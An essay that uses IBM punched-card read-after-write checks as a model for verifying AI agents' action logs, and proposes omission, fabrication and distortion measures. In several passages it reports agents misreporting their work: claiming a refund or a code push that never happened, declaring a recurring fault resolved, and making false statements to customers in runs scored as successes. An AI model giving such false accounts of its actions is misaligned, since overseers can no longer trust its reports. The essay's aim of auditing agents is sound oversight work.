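# Read-after-write checks on card punches as a model for verifying AI agents' action logs

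## Punched cards, AI agents and the records they leave

In a read-after-write check, a machine writes a record, reads it back from the medium, and compares it with the original data. Some punched-card machines in mid-twentieth-century offices did this when copying cards. They read each copy and stopped if its holes differed from the original's. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software tools (running commands, editing files, sending messages), also leaves a record, called the action log. People use that log to find out what the agent did, but it can be wrong. A similar check might show whether the log matches the agent's actions, but this is an argument by analogy and needs testing. An agent does many things, often to systems that other people and programs are changing at the same time, whereas a card punch did one simple thing to one card.

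### Cards, and why offices copied them

A punched card is a stiff paper card that holds data as holes in fixed positions. In a general manual on wiring its machines, IBM (1966) describes the standard card as 80 vertical columns with twelve punching positions in each. Ten of the positions stand for the digits 0 to 9, so one hole records one digit, and a letter takes two holes in the same column. Neighbouring columns form fields. In the manual's example, columns 39 to 43 hold a customer number, so the card for customer 59751 has a 5 in column 39 and a 9 in column 40. Machines read the card with metal brushes. The card insulates each brush from a roller underneath until a hole passes, and then the brush drops through and closes a circuit. The timing of the current identifies the digit.

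Offices copied cards in bulk because most of their data repeated. IBM's *Automatic Punches* (1959) states that more than 90% of business information had already been recorded elsewhere. On the manual's sample invoice, over 93% of the 344 characters were old. Only the customer's order number, the date, the invoice number and the freight charge were new. Keying the rest again cost wages and introduced errors. The manual also describes an aircraft manufacturer with up to 30,000 employees that ran its weekly payroll with just two key punches, keyboard machines for punching holes in cards by hand. The operators keyed cards only for new employees, and automatic punches copied the standing details from master files onto everyone's attendance and job cards. Offices also copied decks to replace worn-out cards or to run two jobs on the same data at once.

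The reproducing punch did this work, copying data from one deck of cards into another. Columbia University Computing History's *IBM Reproducing / Summary Punches* gives the speed of one model, the IBM 514, as 100 cards a minute and dates it to 1945, but the IT History Society says IBM announced it in February 1949 and withdrew the last versions in September 1978. At 100 cards a minute, no clerk could proofread the output, and a single missing hole could be expensive. In IBM's example, an 8 in the thousands column of a billing card fails to punch, causing an error of $8,000.

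IBM called the check on a copied card "comparing". The machine read the source card and the new card together and stopped if their holes differed. The manuals for the 1402, a card reader and punch for computers, use the term "punch check". IBM's *1402 Card Read Punch* (1962) mentions punch check brushes, and another edition describes a punch check station where the machine tests a count of the holes, which is a weaker test than comparing. "Read-after-write" is a data storage term. *Read-after-write verification of data on magnetic storage medium* (Larsen, 1971) is a patent for a tape recorder that wrote one character, ran the tape backwards over the same head to read it, and compared the bits with a copy still held in a register. A mismatch produced an error signal, which could make the recorder erase the character or write it again. The order of operations is the same for cards, and "read-after-write"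 describes it better than either of IBM's terms.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. It cannot open a database or send a parcel, and an agent needs other software to do these things for it. The arrangement has a fixed shape, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out plainly: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model generates a tool call, a structured request for a named operation with given arguments. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the operation and sends a result back. The model then makes another call or writes a final answer. (Engineers also call the runtime a harness or a scaffold.)

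According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, each tool call carries an identifier, the name of the tool and the arguments. The result carries the same identifier, so that the two can be paired, and may also include content and an error flag. A runtime can therefore return a valid result that contains nothing beyond the identifier, and the model has to continue with only that.

The runtime usually belongs to the business that built the application. For some tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the business a record of what ran and what it returned.

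Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* describes the same division of labour for the Gemini models. One of its code samples never contacts a weather service. It gives the model invented figures for Boston, and the model's example answer describes a cold and cloudy day at 38 degrees Fahrenheit. Using invented figures is sensible in a tutorial, but the sample incidentally shows that the model's only information about the result of its call is what the runtime returns, so it can describe the weather confidently without any real weather data.

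### One change of address

Suppose customer 59751 of an online shop has moved from 12 Mill Lane to 40 Harbour Road, and types a request for the shop's agent to send future orders there. That request is the instruction. The model generates a tool call for the operation "update address", with the customer number and "40 Harbour Road" as arguments. The runtime executes the call by sending an update command to the shop's database. The address field in the customer's row now has a new value. The runtime adds an entry to the action log with the time, the operation, the arguments and the word "success". The model then writes a closing message telling the customer that the delivery address is now 40 Harbour Road.

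These six things are separate, but they are easy to treat as one event because they all carry the same address when nothing goes wrong. They are in different places, and three pieces of software (the model, the runtime and the database) produce all of them except the instruction. The table shows the house number in the normal case and in five faults. "Execution" means the command that the runtime actually sent.

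| What happens | Instruction | Tool call | Execution | Database row | Log entry | Closing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The model miscopies the house number in its call | 40 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| The model makes no call and reports success | 40 | none | none | 12 | none | 40 |
| The runtime logs the call, crashes before executing it, and on restarting treats the entry as finished work | 40 | 40 | none | 12 | 40 | 40 |
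| The database is slow, and the runtime gives up and logs a failure just before the update goes through | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | failed | failed |
| Another system restores the old address overnight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 12 | 40 | 40 |

Any two of the six columns differ in at least one row. The faults are all common ones, such as slow databases and crashed programs, and none involves an attempt to deceive.

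The crash is the hardest case for a reader of the log. The instruction, the call, the log entry and the message all give the new address, but the next parcel still goes to Mill Lane. The overnight restoration leaves the same values in those four places and in the row, but in that case the log is true, because the agent did change the address and something else changed it back. Someone who has only the log and the row cannot tell the two cases apart. The row can also match the instruction and the closing message when the agent has done nothing, for example if the model makes no call but a clerk in the shop happens to correct the address by hand that afternoon.

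The literature describes cases much like the row in which the model makes no call. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an engineering article from the software company Salesforce, opens with an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund, although it never called the refund tool and the invoice is still open. The case is imaginary, but Banerjee adds that two runs of one agent with identical code and prompts can differ in this way, with one making the call and the other only describing it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found real examples in recorded sessions of coding agents working for software developers. In one session, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had pushed its changes (sent them to the shared copy of the code). The log for that session contains some file reads, three writes and a status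 check, but no push.

A closing message of this kind is a self-report, which is an account the model generates of its own actions. An action log is any stored record of what an agent is said to have done, whoever or whatever wrote it. The runtime writes the log in the address example, but a model can also write one, in which case the log is also a self-report, even if it looks like a machine record.

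### Who depends on the log

An agent's users mostly read its final report and leave the log alone. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in its final report, which on average referred to about one action in eleven. They also cite interviews with seventeen developers, who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. Such users need the log when a spot check turns up something odd, so it has to be right in those cases especially.

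An incident investigator starts later and has less evidence. If a parcel goes missing six weeks after the customer's request, the database row shows the current address but, unless the database keeps a history, not how it got there. The log may then be the only remaining record of the order of events. Auditors commonly check a sample of entries against other evidence. A sample drawn from the log can reveal an entry with the wrong house number, but it cannot reveal an action missing from the log.

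Evaluators run agents on set tasks and score them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial, which it defines as the complete record, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end the transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Evaluators grade both. In a sample test for a customer-support agent, one grader looks up whether the refund went through, and another checks the tool calls to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation.

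Evaluators who care how an agent reached its result need the transcript as well as the database. Banerjee describes a benchmark, CRMAgentBench, in which an agent fails if it reaches the right final state after using a forbidden tool. A forbidden lookup of another customer's file may leave the database unchanged, and only a record of actions could reveal it, so the score is only as reliable as that record. Anthropic notes that with its own API the transcript is the full list of messages to and from the model, so it contains the calls and the returned results. It shows the execution itself only as the runtime reported it.

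### What to compare, and who compares

Choosing what to compare was easy with a card punch. The source card and the new card used the same code, and the new card was what the office wanted. The machine that punched the new one also compared it with the source.

There are several pairs of records to compare for an agent, and each comparison tests something different. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the closing message with the log, which tests the message but assumes the log is correct. They had a reason to assume this, since the runtime recorded the logs as the calls were made and the model did not write them, but a log could still be wrong. Comparing the log with the tool calls would catch a missing entry but miss the crash in the table, because there the log matches the call even though the command never ran. Comparing the log with the database row catches the crash, but it also flags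 the address that another system restored overnight, where the log was correct.

Choosing who makes the comparison is no easier. In the address example, the runtime executed the call, wrote the log entry and reported the outcome to the model. If the same runtime also compares the log with the result, a fault in it may corrupt both the log and the check. If someone else makes the comparison, they need a way to see what happened without relying on the runtime. Which two things must a check on an agent's log compare, and who must compare them?

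## How card punches checked their own output

Offices that copied cards rarely had to decide who should check the copies, because the equipment that punched a card also checked it, and IBM made both the punching and checking parts. The check varied by model, so an error that stopped one machine could go unnoticed in another. The IBM 514 reproducing punch compared the holes in the new card with those in the source card. The IBM 1402 counted the holes in the new card and compared the count with the data. The IBM 1442 checked the magnets that trigger the punches, and its manual doesn't describe any reading of the card afterwards.

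### Comparing on the IBM 514

The 514 runs source cards through its read feed and blank cards through its punch feed at the same time. Each card travels with its long top edge first, so the machine handles one row at a time, across all 80 columns. According to IBM's 1959 manual, the read feed has 80 reproducing brushes followed by 80 comparing brushes. The punch feed has 80 punches followed by 80 punch brushes, which read the card just punched. The machine keeps the four stations in step, so when row 4 of one card is at the reproducing brushes, row 4 of another card is at each of the other three stations.

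Suppose a source card has a 4 in column 1. As row 4 passes the reproducing brushes, the brush for column 1 drops through the hole and sends an electrical pulse to the punch for column 1. Row 4 of the blank card is under the punches at that moment, so the punch cuts a 4. Both cards then advance one station, which takes one card cycle, or 0.6 seconds at 100 cards a minute. There, the comparing brushes read the source card again while the punch brushes read the copy. According to *The IBM Reproducer*, a training text on the 514, wires carry the pulses from the two brushes to opposite sides of a comparing magnet. If both pulses arrive together, the magnet stays balanced and the machine keeps running. If the copy has no 4, only the source card produces a pulse, the magnet goes out of balance, and the machine stops. A light comes on, and an indicator on the front shows the position of the error.

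This check takes almost no extra time because the machine compares the last pair while punching the next card. As a result, one more card is already under the punches when the machine finds a mistake.

The second reading of the source card is the best part of the design. Suppose a dirty reproducing brush misses the 4, so the punch receives no pulse and cuts no hole. A check that compared the copy with the pulses sent to the punches would miss the error, but the 514 catches it because a different brush reads the source card again. The machine also stops if a comparing brush or a punch brush breaks, because only one side of the magnet then gets a pulse. The operator has to deal with a false alarm, but that is much better than a check that has stopped working unnoticed.

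*The IBM Reproducer* gives students an exercise in which a card with an 8 already punched in column 1 has been left among the blanks, and the machine correctly copies a 4 into the same column. Comparing the original with the copy detects the error. Both cards produce a pulse at row 4, but only the copy produces one at row 8, so the machine stops. The 514 therefore tests every position in the finished column, including those it did not try to punch.

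### Choosing the columns

The 514 compares only the columns its operator selects by plugging wires into the control panel, a removable board with 680 sockets. One set of wires runs from the reproducing brushes to the punches and determines what the machine copies. A separate set runs from the comparing brushes and the punch brushes to the comparing magnets.

In the training text's main example, a company copies details from its employees' earnings cards onto their weekly attendance cards. The department number moves from columns 14–16 to columns 19–21, and the employee's serial number moves from columns 17–21 to columns 30–34. Including the initials and surname, the machine copies 21 columns, and the operator has to wire one comparing magnet for each column to check them. This would be hard to check by eye, because a person would have to match every pair of cards and remember which field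 had moved where.

If the operator forgets one of the two wires to a magnet, the machine stops at the first hole in that column, because a pulse reaches only one side of the magnet. If the operator forgets both, no pulse reaches the magnet, so the magnet stays balanced and the machine runs normally without checking that column.

The wiring can also leave out data on purpose. The surname takes up fourteen columns on the earnings card but only eleven on the attendance card, so a fourteen-letter surname loses its last three letters. The comparison still succeeds because it covers only the eleven columns the operator selected. A successful comparison therefore shows only that the copy matches the source card in the columns wired for comparison.

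A wiring mistake can affect both the copying and the check. *The IBM Reproducer* has students draw the comparing wires on the diagram where they have already drawn the copying wires. A student who misread the card layout and took the serial number from the wrong columns could easily repeat the mistake when drawing the comparing wires. The machine would then copy the wrong field, compare it with the same wrong field, and keep running.

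The operator must also allow for intended differences between the source card and the copy. In one exercise, some source cards have an extra hole in column 17 that acts as a control signal and does not belong on the copy. The operator has to exclude this hole from both the copying and the comparison. Otherwise the machine stops at a correct card.

IBM sold the comparing feature with either 45 or 80 magnets. It considered 45 enough for many jobs because some of the remaining columns often held the same data on every card, and staff could check those by eye. The indicator showed the magnet's number, which could differ from the card column's number. If column 25 was connected to magnet 37, an error in column 25 appeared as 37, so IBM advised customers to make the numbers match where they could.

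To argue for buying the feature, IBM gave the example of a missing 8 that makes a billing card wrong by $8,000. The manual adds that the customer's accounting controls would reveal such an error anyway, since the totals would not balance until someone corrected it. But staff would then have to search the whole deck for the bad card, whereas comparing stops the machine at that card and shows which column is wrong.

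### Copies of copies

Gangpunching puts the same data into many cards, such as today's date into the card for every paid bill. The operator places a card with the date, called the master card, at the front of the deck. The punch brushes read it and send pulses to the punches, which cut the same holes in the card behind. That card then moves to the punch brushes and becomes the pattern for the next one, so only one card is copied directly from the master.

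Mistakes spread through the deck as a result. If the machine fails to cut a hole in card 200, card 201 has no hole to copy, and neither does any card after it. This also makes the deck easy to check. IBM recommends comparing the master with the last card, and *The IBM Reproducer* states that if those two agree, all the cards between them are correct. This is almost always true, because a lost hole can return only if another fault cuts it again in the same place. The comparison does not show where a mistake began, but an operator can find that by looking at a few cards in the middle.

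IBM also suggests holding the deck up to the light and looking through the holes. A single card with a missing hole blocks the light. But an extra hole that first appears halfway through the deck stays hidden because the earlier cards cover it, so comparing the master with the last card is the better test.

Some decks contain many groups, each with its own master card. In a payroll deck, each employee's master might be followed by job tickets that need that employee's hourly rate. Checking the last card of each group by eye takes too long when the groups are small, so IBM recommends machine comparing. After three or four hundred cards, the operator moves the punched cards to the read feed, where the machine compares each card with the one behind it while the punch feed carries on with new cards. The operator has to make the machine skip the comparison between one employee's last ticket and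 the next employee's master, since those cards should differ. The machine also has to stop punching there. Otherwise it punches the old rate over the new one on the next master and goes on to mispunch the cards that follow, which IBM calls "lacing".

A simpler test needs no second card. An optional device on the machine checks for blank columns and columns with several holes. According to the manual, these make up 98% of gangpunching errors, and checking for them alone is satisfactory. It gives no source for the figure. The test cannot detect a wrong digit, such as a 5 punched in place of a 4, because the column still has exactly one hole.

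### Counting holes on the IBM 1402

The 1402 punches data from a computer's memory, so it usually has no source card to read again. IBM (1962) describes four machine cycles for each card. In the first two, the card moves from the hopper to a blank station and then to the punches. In the third, the machine punches the card and establishes a hole count. In the fourth, the card passes another set of brushes at the punch check station, and the machine tests the count. IBM's *1402 Card Read Punch CE Manual of Instruction* (1963), written for service engineers, confirms that the machine reads the card at this station after punching it. Like the 514, the 1402 reads the punched holes, but it uses much less of that information.

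*IBM 1401, A Modern Theory of Operation* (Fedorkow and Shirriff, 2017), a guide for people restoring the 1401, one of the computers that used the 1402, gives the most detailed account of the count. It explains that the computer keeps just two bits for each column rather than a full count of the holes. One bit records whether the column has any holes, and the other flips at every hole, so it shows whether the number is odd or even. On the second count, any hole clears the first bit, and every hole flips the other bit again. If either bit is still set at the end, the machine signals an error.

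The test is slightly stronger than a plain odd-even check because it detects the loss of every hole in a column as well as the loss of one. It cannot distinguish one hole from three. It also misses two holes in a column that should be blank, because they flip one bit twice and clear another that is already clear, leaving both unchanged.

This account is a modern reconstruction from IBM's circuit diagrams. Shirriff set it out in June 2015 in correspondence preserved as ibm-1401.info's *Core Memory e-mail*, and the guide took it from there, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence. Shirriff was explaining how the computer reads cards, and noted only that the same circuits take their bits from elsewhere during punching. One of the guide's contributors mentions never having asked what completes the check after a card is punched. The punch side very probably uses the same two bits,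 but neither document traces it step by step.

### How often the count misses an error

A simple calculation shows how good such a test can be. A column has twelve positions. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them is wrong, meaning that it lacks a hole it should have or has a hole it should not, and assume that errors in different positions are independent. A plain odd-even check misses a column if it contains an even number of errors. When *q* is small, this nearly always means two errors. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ways to choose two positions out of twelve, so the check misses about 66*q*² of all columns. (The exact figure is ½[1 + (1 − 2*q*)¹²] − (1 − *q*)¹².)

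The 1402's extra bit makes hardly any difference to this figure. It catches a pair of errors only when a column that should have exactly two holes, as a letter does, has none. That is one pair out of 66, so the rate is about 65*q*² for a letter and still 66*q*² for a digit or a blank. A true count of the holes would catch far more pairs. In a column with one digit, it would miss only the eleven pairs in which the right hole is missing and a wrong one appears.

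Suppose *q* is one in a million, an invented figure. A card has 960 positions, so about one card in 1,040 contains an error. At the 1402's top speed of 250 cards a minute, the machine would stop roughly every four minutes. A bad card would get past the check about once in 190 million cards, or once in 17 months of continuous punching.

That result depends heavily on the errors being independent, and many mechanical faults cause linked errors. If a punch acts one row too late, it makes a 5 instead of a 4. This single fault makes two positions wrong but leaves the number of holes correct. If it happened in one column in a million, a bad card would get through every 12,500 cards, or about every fifty minutes. The engineers' manual describes a station that lines the card up before punching. A card that left this station one row out of place could have the wrong digit in every column and still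 pass. The 514, however, stops if a single hole is in the wrong row.

The extra bit is more useful for catching a broken punch. The 1402 has one punch for each column, which cuts all the holes in that column as the rows go by, so a broken punch leaves its column blank. Letters have two holes each, so a plain odd-even check would accept a column of names with every letter missing, whereas the 1402 would stop at the first missing letter.

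### Cards that missed the check

The 1402 punches each card one cycle before checking it, so while the machine is running, there is always one card that has been punched but not checked. IBM warns operators that when they clear the machine, the last three cards to come out are unfinished. The first is unchecked, though it looks just like a good card, and the other two are blank.

After an error on most models, the operator runs out the remaining cards and takes the last four from the stacker. The oldest is the card that failed, which the operator inspects and corrects if necessary. The operator throws away the other three, including the one with unchecked data, and the computer punches that data again on a fresh card. Repeating the work is safe because a discarded card affects nothing else.

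### Checking the magnets on the IBM 1442

The 1442 punches one column at a time instead of one row at a time. The card first passes a read station, where twelve light sensors detect the holes in each column, and then moves to the punches. IBM's manual for the 1442 describes its punch check as "a read back or echo check between the actuated punch magnets" and the character in the computer's memory.

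The check most likely sensed only the magnets in the punching mechanism, not the holes in the card. The terms "read back" and "echo check" suggest different things. Reading back a card means looking at the holes, while an echo check only confirms that the punching mechanism received the signal to punch and acted on it. Another passage in the manual says that the machine takes the code it has just punched, translates it back, and compares it with the character in memory, which sounds more like reading the card. But the only hole sensors the manual describes are at the read station, which the column has already passed, and the machine completes the check before it punches the next column. The manual does not explain whether the check detected the current in the magnets' coils or the movement of the parts they pull.

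A punch's magnet can work correctly and still not produce a hole. A drawing of the 1442 mechanism in Fedorkow and Shirriff's guide shows that the magnet only moves a small piece of metal, called an interposer, into the gap between a heavy bar and the punch. A motor then drives the bar down, and the bar pushes the punch through the card only if the interposer is in the gap. Shirriff (2015), in *The 1402 card reader/punch*, describes a similar arrangement on the 1402 and explains that it lets the magnet work with very little force. But the interposer can jam or the punch can break afterward. The brushes at the 1402's next station would usually reveal the missing hole, while the 1442's check would find no error because the magnet had worked correctly.

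Such a fault could ruin a whole deck. Because the 1442 punches column by column, it needs a punch for each row, and a broken punch in row 4 would leave every 4 off every card. To check the holes, an office could put the finished deck back in the hopper and have a program compare the cards with the original data. On this pass, the machine would read each column twice and compare the readings. It would also test the light sensors between cards, which is useful because a dead sensor produces the same wrong reading both times.

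Users of the 1442 could also choose what happened after an error. If the "I/O check-stop" switch was on, a failed punch check stopped the machine. If it was off, a light came on but the machine kept feeding and punching cards, and the program had to test for the error. Turning the switch off made sense because a program could deal with a bad card faster than an operator could. IBM says one model of the 1402 needs little attention because programs can handle most errors. But if the programmer forgot to include the test, the machine would finish the deck with the bad card somewhere in it.

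### Four faults

The table shows how the three checks respond to four faults. In each case, the new card should have a 4 in a certain column. The 1402 is the basic model, and the 1442's check is assumed to sense only the magnets.

| Fault | 514: comparing | 1402: hole count | 1442: punch check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine never cuts the 4 | Stops: only the source card has a hole in row 4 | Stops: there should be one hole and there are none | Stops if the magnet failed; passes if the magnet worked and the punch did not |
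| The machine never cuts the 4, and the card already has an 8 in that column | Stops: the cards differ in rows 4 and 8 | Passes: there should be one hole and there is one | Same as above; the 8 makes no difference |
| The source is wrong and has a 7 instead of a 4 | Passes: both cards have a 7 | Passes: the memory has a 7 and the card has one hole | Passes: the magnet for the 7 worked as ordered |
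| Nobody has wired the column | Passes if both comparing wires are missing; stops at the first hole if only one is | No such wiring; passes if the program leaves the column blank | No such wiring; passes if the program never sends the column |

The 1402 checks each column by counting its holes, which gives the wrong result when the machine is supposed to punch a 4 in a column that already has an 8. If it fails to punch the 4, the column has one hole, which matches the expected count, and the card passes. If it punches the 4 correctly, the column has two holes and the machine stops. An optional feature called Punch Feed Read fixes this by reading the card before punching and adding the existing holes to the expected count. The count for this column is then two, so the machine stops if the 4 is missing.

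IBM mentions a false alarm that the feature itself causes. The letter K consists of holes in rows 2 and 11. If a program punches a K in a column that already has a hole in row 2, the machine counts that hole once when it reads the card and again when it punches the K. Its count is then three, but the column has only two holes, so it reports an error even though the K is correct.

Two of the machines have no wires that an operator could forget to connect, but they can still miss a column that was wrongly left blank. The computer compares the card with the data the program sent to the punch, so if the programmer left out a field, both are blank there and the check passes.

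### Typing the data twice

All three machines accept a wrong source, so offices used key verification to catch that kind of mistake. One operator typed the data from a paper document on a key punch. A second operator then put the finished cards into a verifier and typed the same document again. The verifier compared each keystroke with the holes in the card and signalled when they didn't match. IBM's *24-Base Machines* (1965) lists the IBM 56 Card Verifier separately from the card punches, although they shared basic machinery.

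Key verification compares the card with the document, so it can catch a 7 that the first operator typed instead of a 4. Comparing on the 514 cannot catch this error, because by then the 7 is on the source card. But key verification takes much longer. IBM gives the example of an office that adds 31 columns of product details to 4,000 sales cards a day. Typing the details takes 12.4 hours, or 10,000 keystrokes an hour, and verifying them takes another 12.4 hours. Gangpunching the same details from master cards takes about 2.8 hours, including sorting, and IBM says that comparing adds no significant time.

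Offices therefore had good reason to type and verify a master card once and have the machines copy it. IBM recommends this for pay calculations, where a master card can hold the result of multiplying 42 hours by $2.25. Once someone has proved the result correct, the office can copy it without repeating the proof. But if the master card is wrong, the machine copies the error onto every card in the group, and each copy passes the comparison.

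The second operator could catch the first one's slips, but both worked from the same piece of paper. If a handwritten 1 looked like a 7, they might both type a 7. If a customer had written the wrong account number, both operators would type it as written, and the verifier would accept the card.

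## What an agent's log should be compared with

Every check on a card punch starts from a complete specification of the finished card, whether a source card, data in memory or a paper form. Applying the IBM 514's check to an agent requires a counterpart for each part of the check. The table lists these counterparts for the change-of-address example.

| Part of the 514 | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
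| Source card | The customer's request |
| Reproducing brushes | The model, which reads the request and generates a tool call |
| Punch | The runtime, which sends the update command |
| New card | The customer's row in the database, and also the log entry |
| Comparing brushes | A second reading of the request that does not rely on the model's first one |
| Punch brushes | A fresh look at the row after the update |
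| Comparing magnet | A program that compares the request with the row |

Any agent that can update a database has the parts needed to make the update, but it has no equivalent of the comparing brushes, the punch brushes or the magnet unless someone adds them.

### One check becomes two

The analogy fails at the new card, because it corresponds to both the agent's database row and its log entry. A punched card is both the product the office wanted and the record of what the punch did. Anyone can see which holes the machine cut by looking at the card, and there is no separate list of holes that might be wrong. An agent's product is the database row, and its log entry is a separate statement about that row, stored somewhere else.

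*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) includes this separation in a formal model of the runtime. One component can block an action before execution, and another turns the run's history into the record that auditors read. Only an idealised runtime records the full history word for word.

The punch check therefore becomes two checks. An effect check compares the effect with the instruction, and a log check compares the log with what the agent did. An agent can pass either one and fail the other. In the change-of-address example, a miscopied house number appears in both the row and the log, so the log accurately records the wrong address. If a slow update goes through after the runtime has logged a failure, the parcels go to the right house but the log is wrong.

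The effect check has a simple, exact form, which *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls a postcondition. It tests the state of the world after an action, without referring to the log, and returns 1 only if every expected effect is present. For a new invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A test that only looks for the row would accept an invoice for the wrong amount. Someone has to write these conditions for each task, because software cannot infer them from the tool call alone.

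A correct outcome is weak evidence that the rest of the run was in order. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service that mostly scores the final outcome. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes contained a violation, such as a false statement to the customer or a broken company rule. One of their tests compares the actions an agent claims to have taken with the calls it made, which is close to a log check. But the range also includes ignored questions and misread preferences, and a language model judged the runs, so it is not an estimate of how often agents' records are false.

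An action's effects can also disappear, unlike a punched hole. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved. Each time, a test write had succeeded before the fault came back. A log entry for that write would be true, even though the database was broken again a second later.

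A log check should compare the log with the actions the agent executed, not just with the state they left behind. Suppose the agent writes "14 Harbour Road" to a row, notices the mistake and changes it to "40 Harbour Road". The row ends up the same as if the agent had written the correct address the first time, but a correct log has two entries.

### What an instruction leaves open

A source card shows in advance which positions should be punched and which should stay blank. The customer's request is much less complete because it gives the new address but does not specify whether the agent should look up the account first, confirm the customer's identity, or redirect a parcel that the warehouse has already packed.

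Agents fill these gaps differently each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, but the arguments overlapped by only 0.69, and by 0.52 when requests were deliberately vague. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, and newer ones may vary less.

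Most of this variation was harmless. Yagubyan found no significant link between success and consistency in the arguments an agent gave its tools, since an agent can word a search in several ways and still find the right record. Inconsistent choice of tools, however, was associated with failure. A check as strict as the 514's, which stops at any difference, would often stop when the agent's work was correct.

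Running the agent again does not provide a source card to compare the log with either. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact comparison treats two runs as different if one contains a single extra action. Once two runs diverge, their later actions start from different conditions, so a later difference does not necessarily mean that either run contains a mistake.

The log check fits the punched-card method better. Many sequences of actions might be acceptable before the agent acts, but afterwards only one has happened, and it determines the operation, arguments, time and result that each log entry should contain. The executed actions therefore correspond to the source card, and the log to the new card.

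An agent's log should be compared with a reference record, which is a second record of the same actions, made by another route. It corresponds to the second reading of the source card by the 514's comparing brushes.

### Omission, fabrication and distortion

Let *E* be the set of executed actions and *L* the set of log entries. Give every action an identifier, and match a log entry to an action if they have the same one. A log can then contain three kinds of error:

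- Omissions are the actions in *E* with no match in *L*, written *E* \ *L*.
- Fabrications are the entries in *L* with no match in *E*, written *L* \ *E*.
- Distortions are matched pairs, in *E* ∩ *L*, whose details differ.

Auditors of company accounts make a similar distinction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes two terms from an international auditing standard: "occurrence", which means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness", which means that the record includes every event. Fabrications violate the first and omissions the second.

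The identifier has to be separate from the details. If an entry had to agree with an action in every detail to match it, an entry with the wrong house number would match nothing. The entry would count as a fabrication and the real action as an omission. On the 514, a 5 punched in place of a 4 likewise produces two mismatches, one in row 4 and one in row 5.

Each execution also needs its own identifier. Two refunds of $20 to the same customer are two actions, even if their details are identical. The tool call's identifier is not always enough, because a runtime that retries a call after a timeout may pay the refund twice.

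Suppose an agent executes 200 actions and its log has 198 entries. Of these, 190 correspond to executed actions, but 5 of those give the wrong arguments. The other 8 entries are fabricated. The log also omits 10 actions, so it has 10 + 8 + 5 = 23 errors.

Comparing totals has the same weakness as counting holes. The totals differ by only 2 because eight fabrications cancel out eight of the omissions and the distortions do not affect the totals. With two more fabrications, the totals would be equal even though the log would have 25 errors.

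Each error rate has its own denominator. The omission rate is 10 out of 200 executed actions, or 5%. The fabrication rate is 8 out of 198 log entries, or about 4%, and the distortion rate is 5 out of 190 matched pairs, or about 2.6%. A single "accuracy" figure for the log would not distinguish these three kinds of error.

An auditor who picks 20 log entries at random and checks them properly has about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the 13 bad entries. To find any of the ten omissions, the auditor has to start with the executed actions and look for them in the log. A random sample of 20 actions has about a 66% chance of including an omitted one. Zhao and colleagues note that financial auditors test completeness in this direction, by tracing items from independent sources into the company's books.

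Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested comparison in both directions on the records of coding agents. They made one change to a copy of each record and compared the copy with a separate ledger of the same run. In one set of tests, with the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison found 29 of 30 omissions, 19 of 19 fabrications and 16 of 17 altered items. The search for fabricated or altered items flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On another set, a language model that had only the record noticed about half of the changes. The researchers planted these errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

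### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose two measures of how well a record captures an agent's actions. They count only the actions relevant to the organisation's policies, such as payments, file changes and approvals. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of these actions that appear in the record at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all relevant actions

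Record Fidelity (RF) measures how much of each action the record preserves. For every action that appears, it takes the fields that someone would need to reconstruct the action's outward effect and finds the share of them in the record. RF is the average of these shares:

RF = average of (needed fields in the record ÷ needed fields)

If all 200 actions in the example are relevant, the ACR is 190 ÷ 200, or 0.95. Suppose each action needs four fields: the operation, the arguments, the result and the time. If every matched entry has all four, RF is 1 even though five entries have wrong arguments, because RF counts the fields that survive, whether or not their values are true. A stricter version that counted only correct values would give (185 + 5 × 0.75) ÷ 190, or about 0.993.

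The two measures can differ widely. If a log recorded only the tool name for each of the 200 actions, its ACR would be a perfect 1 but its RF would be 0.25. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes real logs with this kind of gap. They kept the tool names but not always the arguments and results. In some cases, the software had rewritten the log and left the tool outputs empty.

The eight fabrications change neither measure, because the definitions assume that every entry is an observation of at least one real step. Zhao and colleagues, whose paper builds on *Auditable Agents*, similarly assume in their proofs that the organisation under audit may leave out an action but "never records one it did not take".

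This assumption is too generous, because ordinary software faults can produce fabrications, as the crash in the address example did. In a related case from *Replayable Financial Agents*, the software filled in the last option on the list, such as "investigate" or "quarantine", when it could not find an allowed decision in the model's output. The stored records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. Anyone who reports ACR and RF should therefore also report the fabrication rate.

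### What *Auditable Agents* found in existing systems

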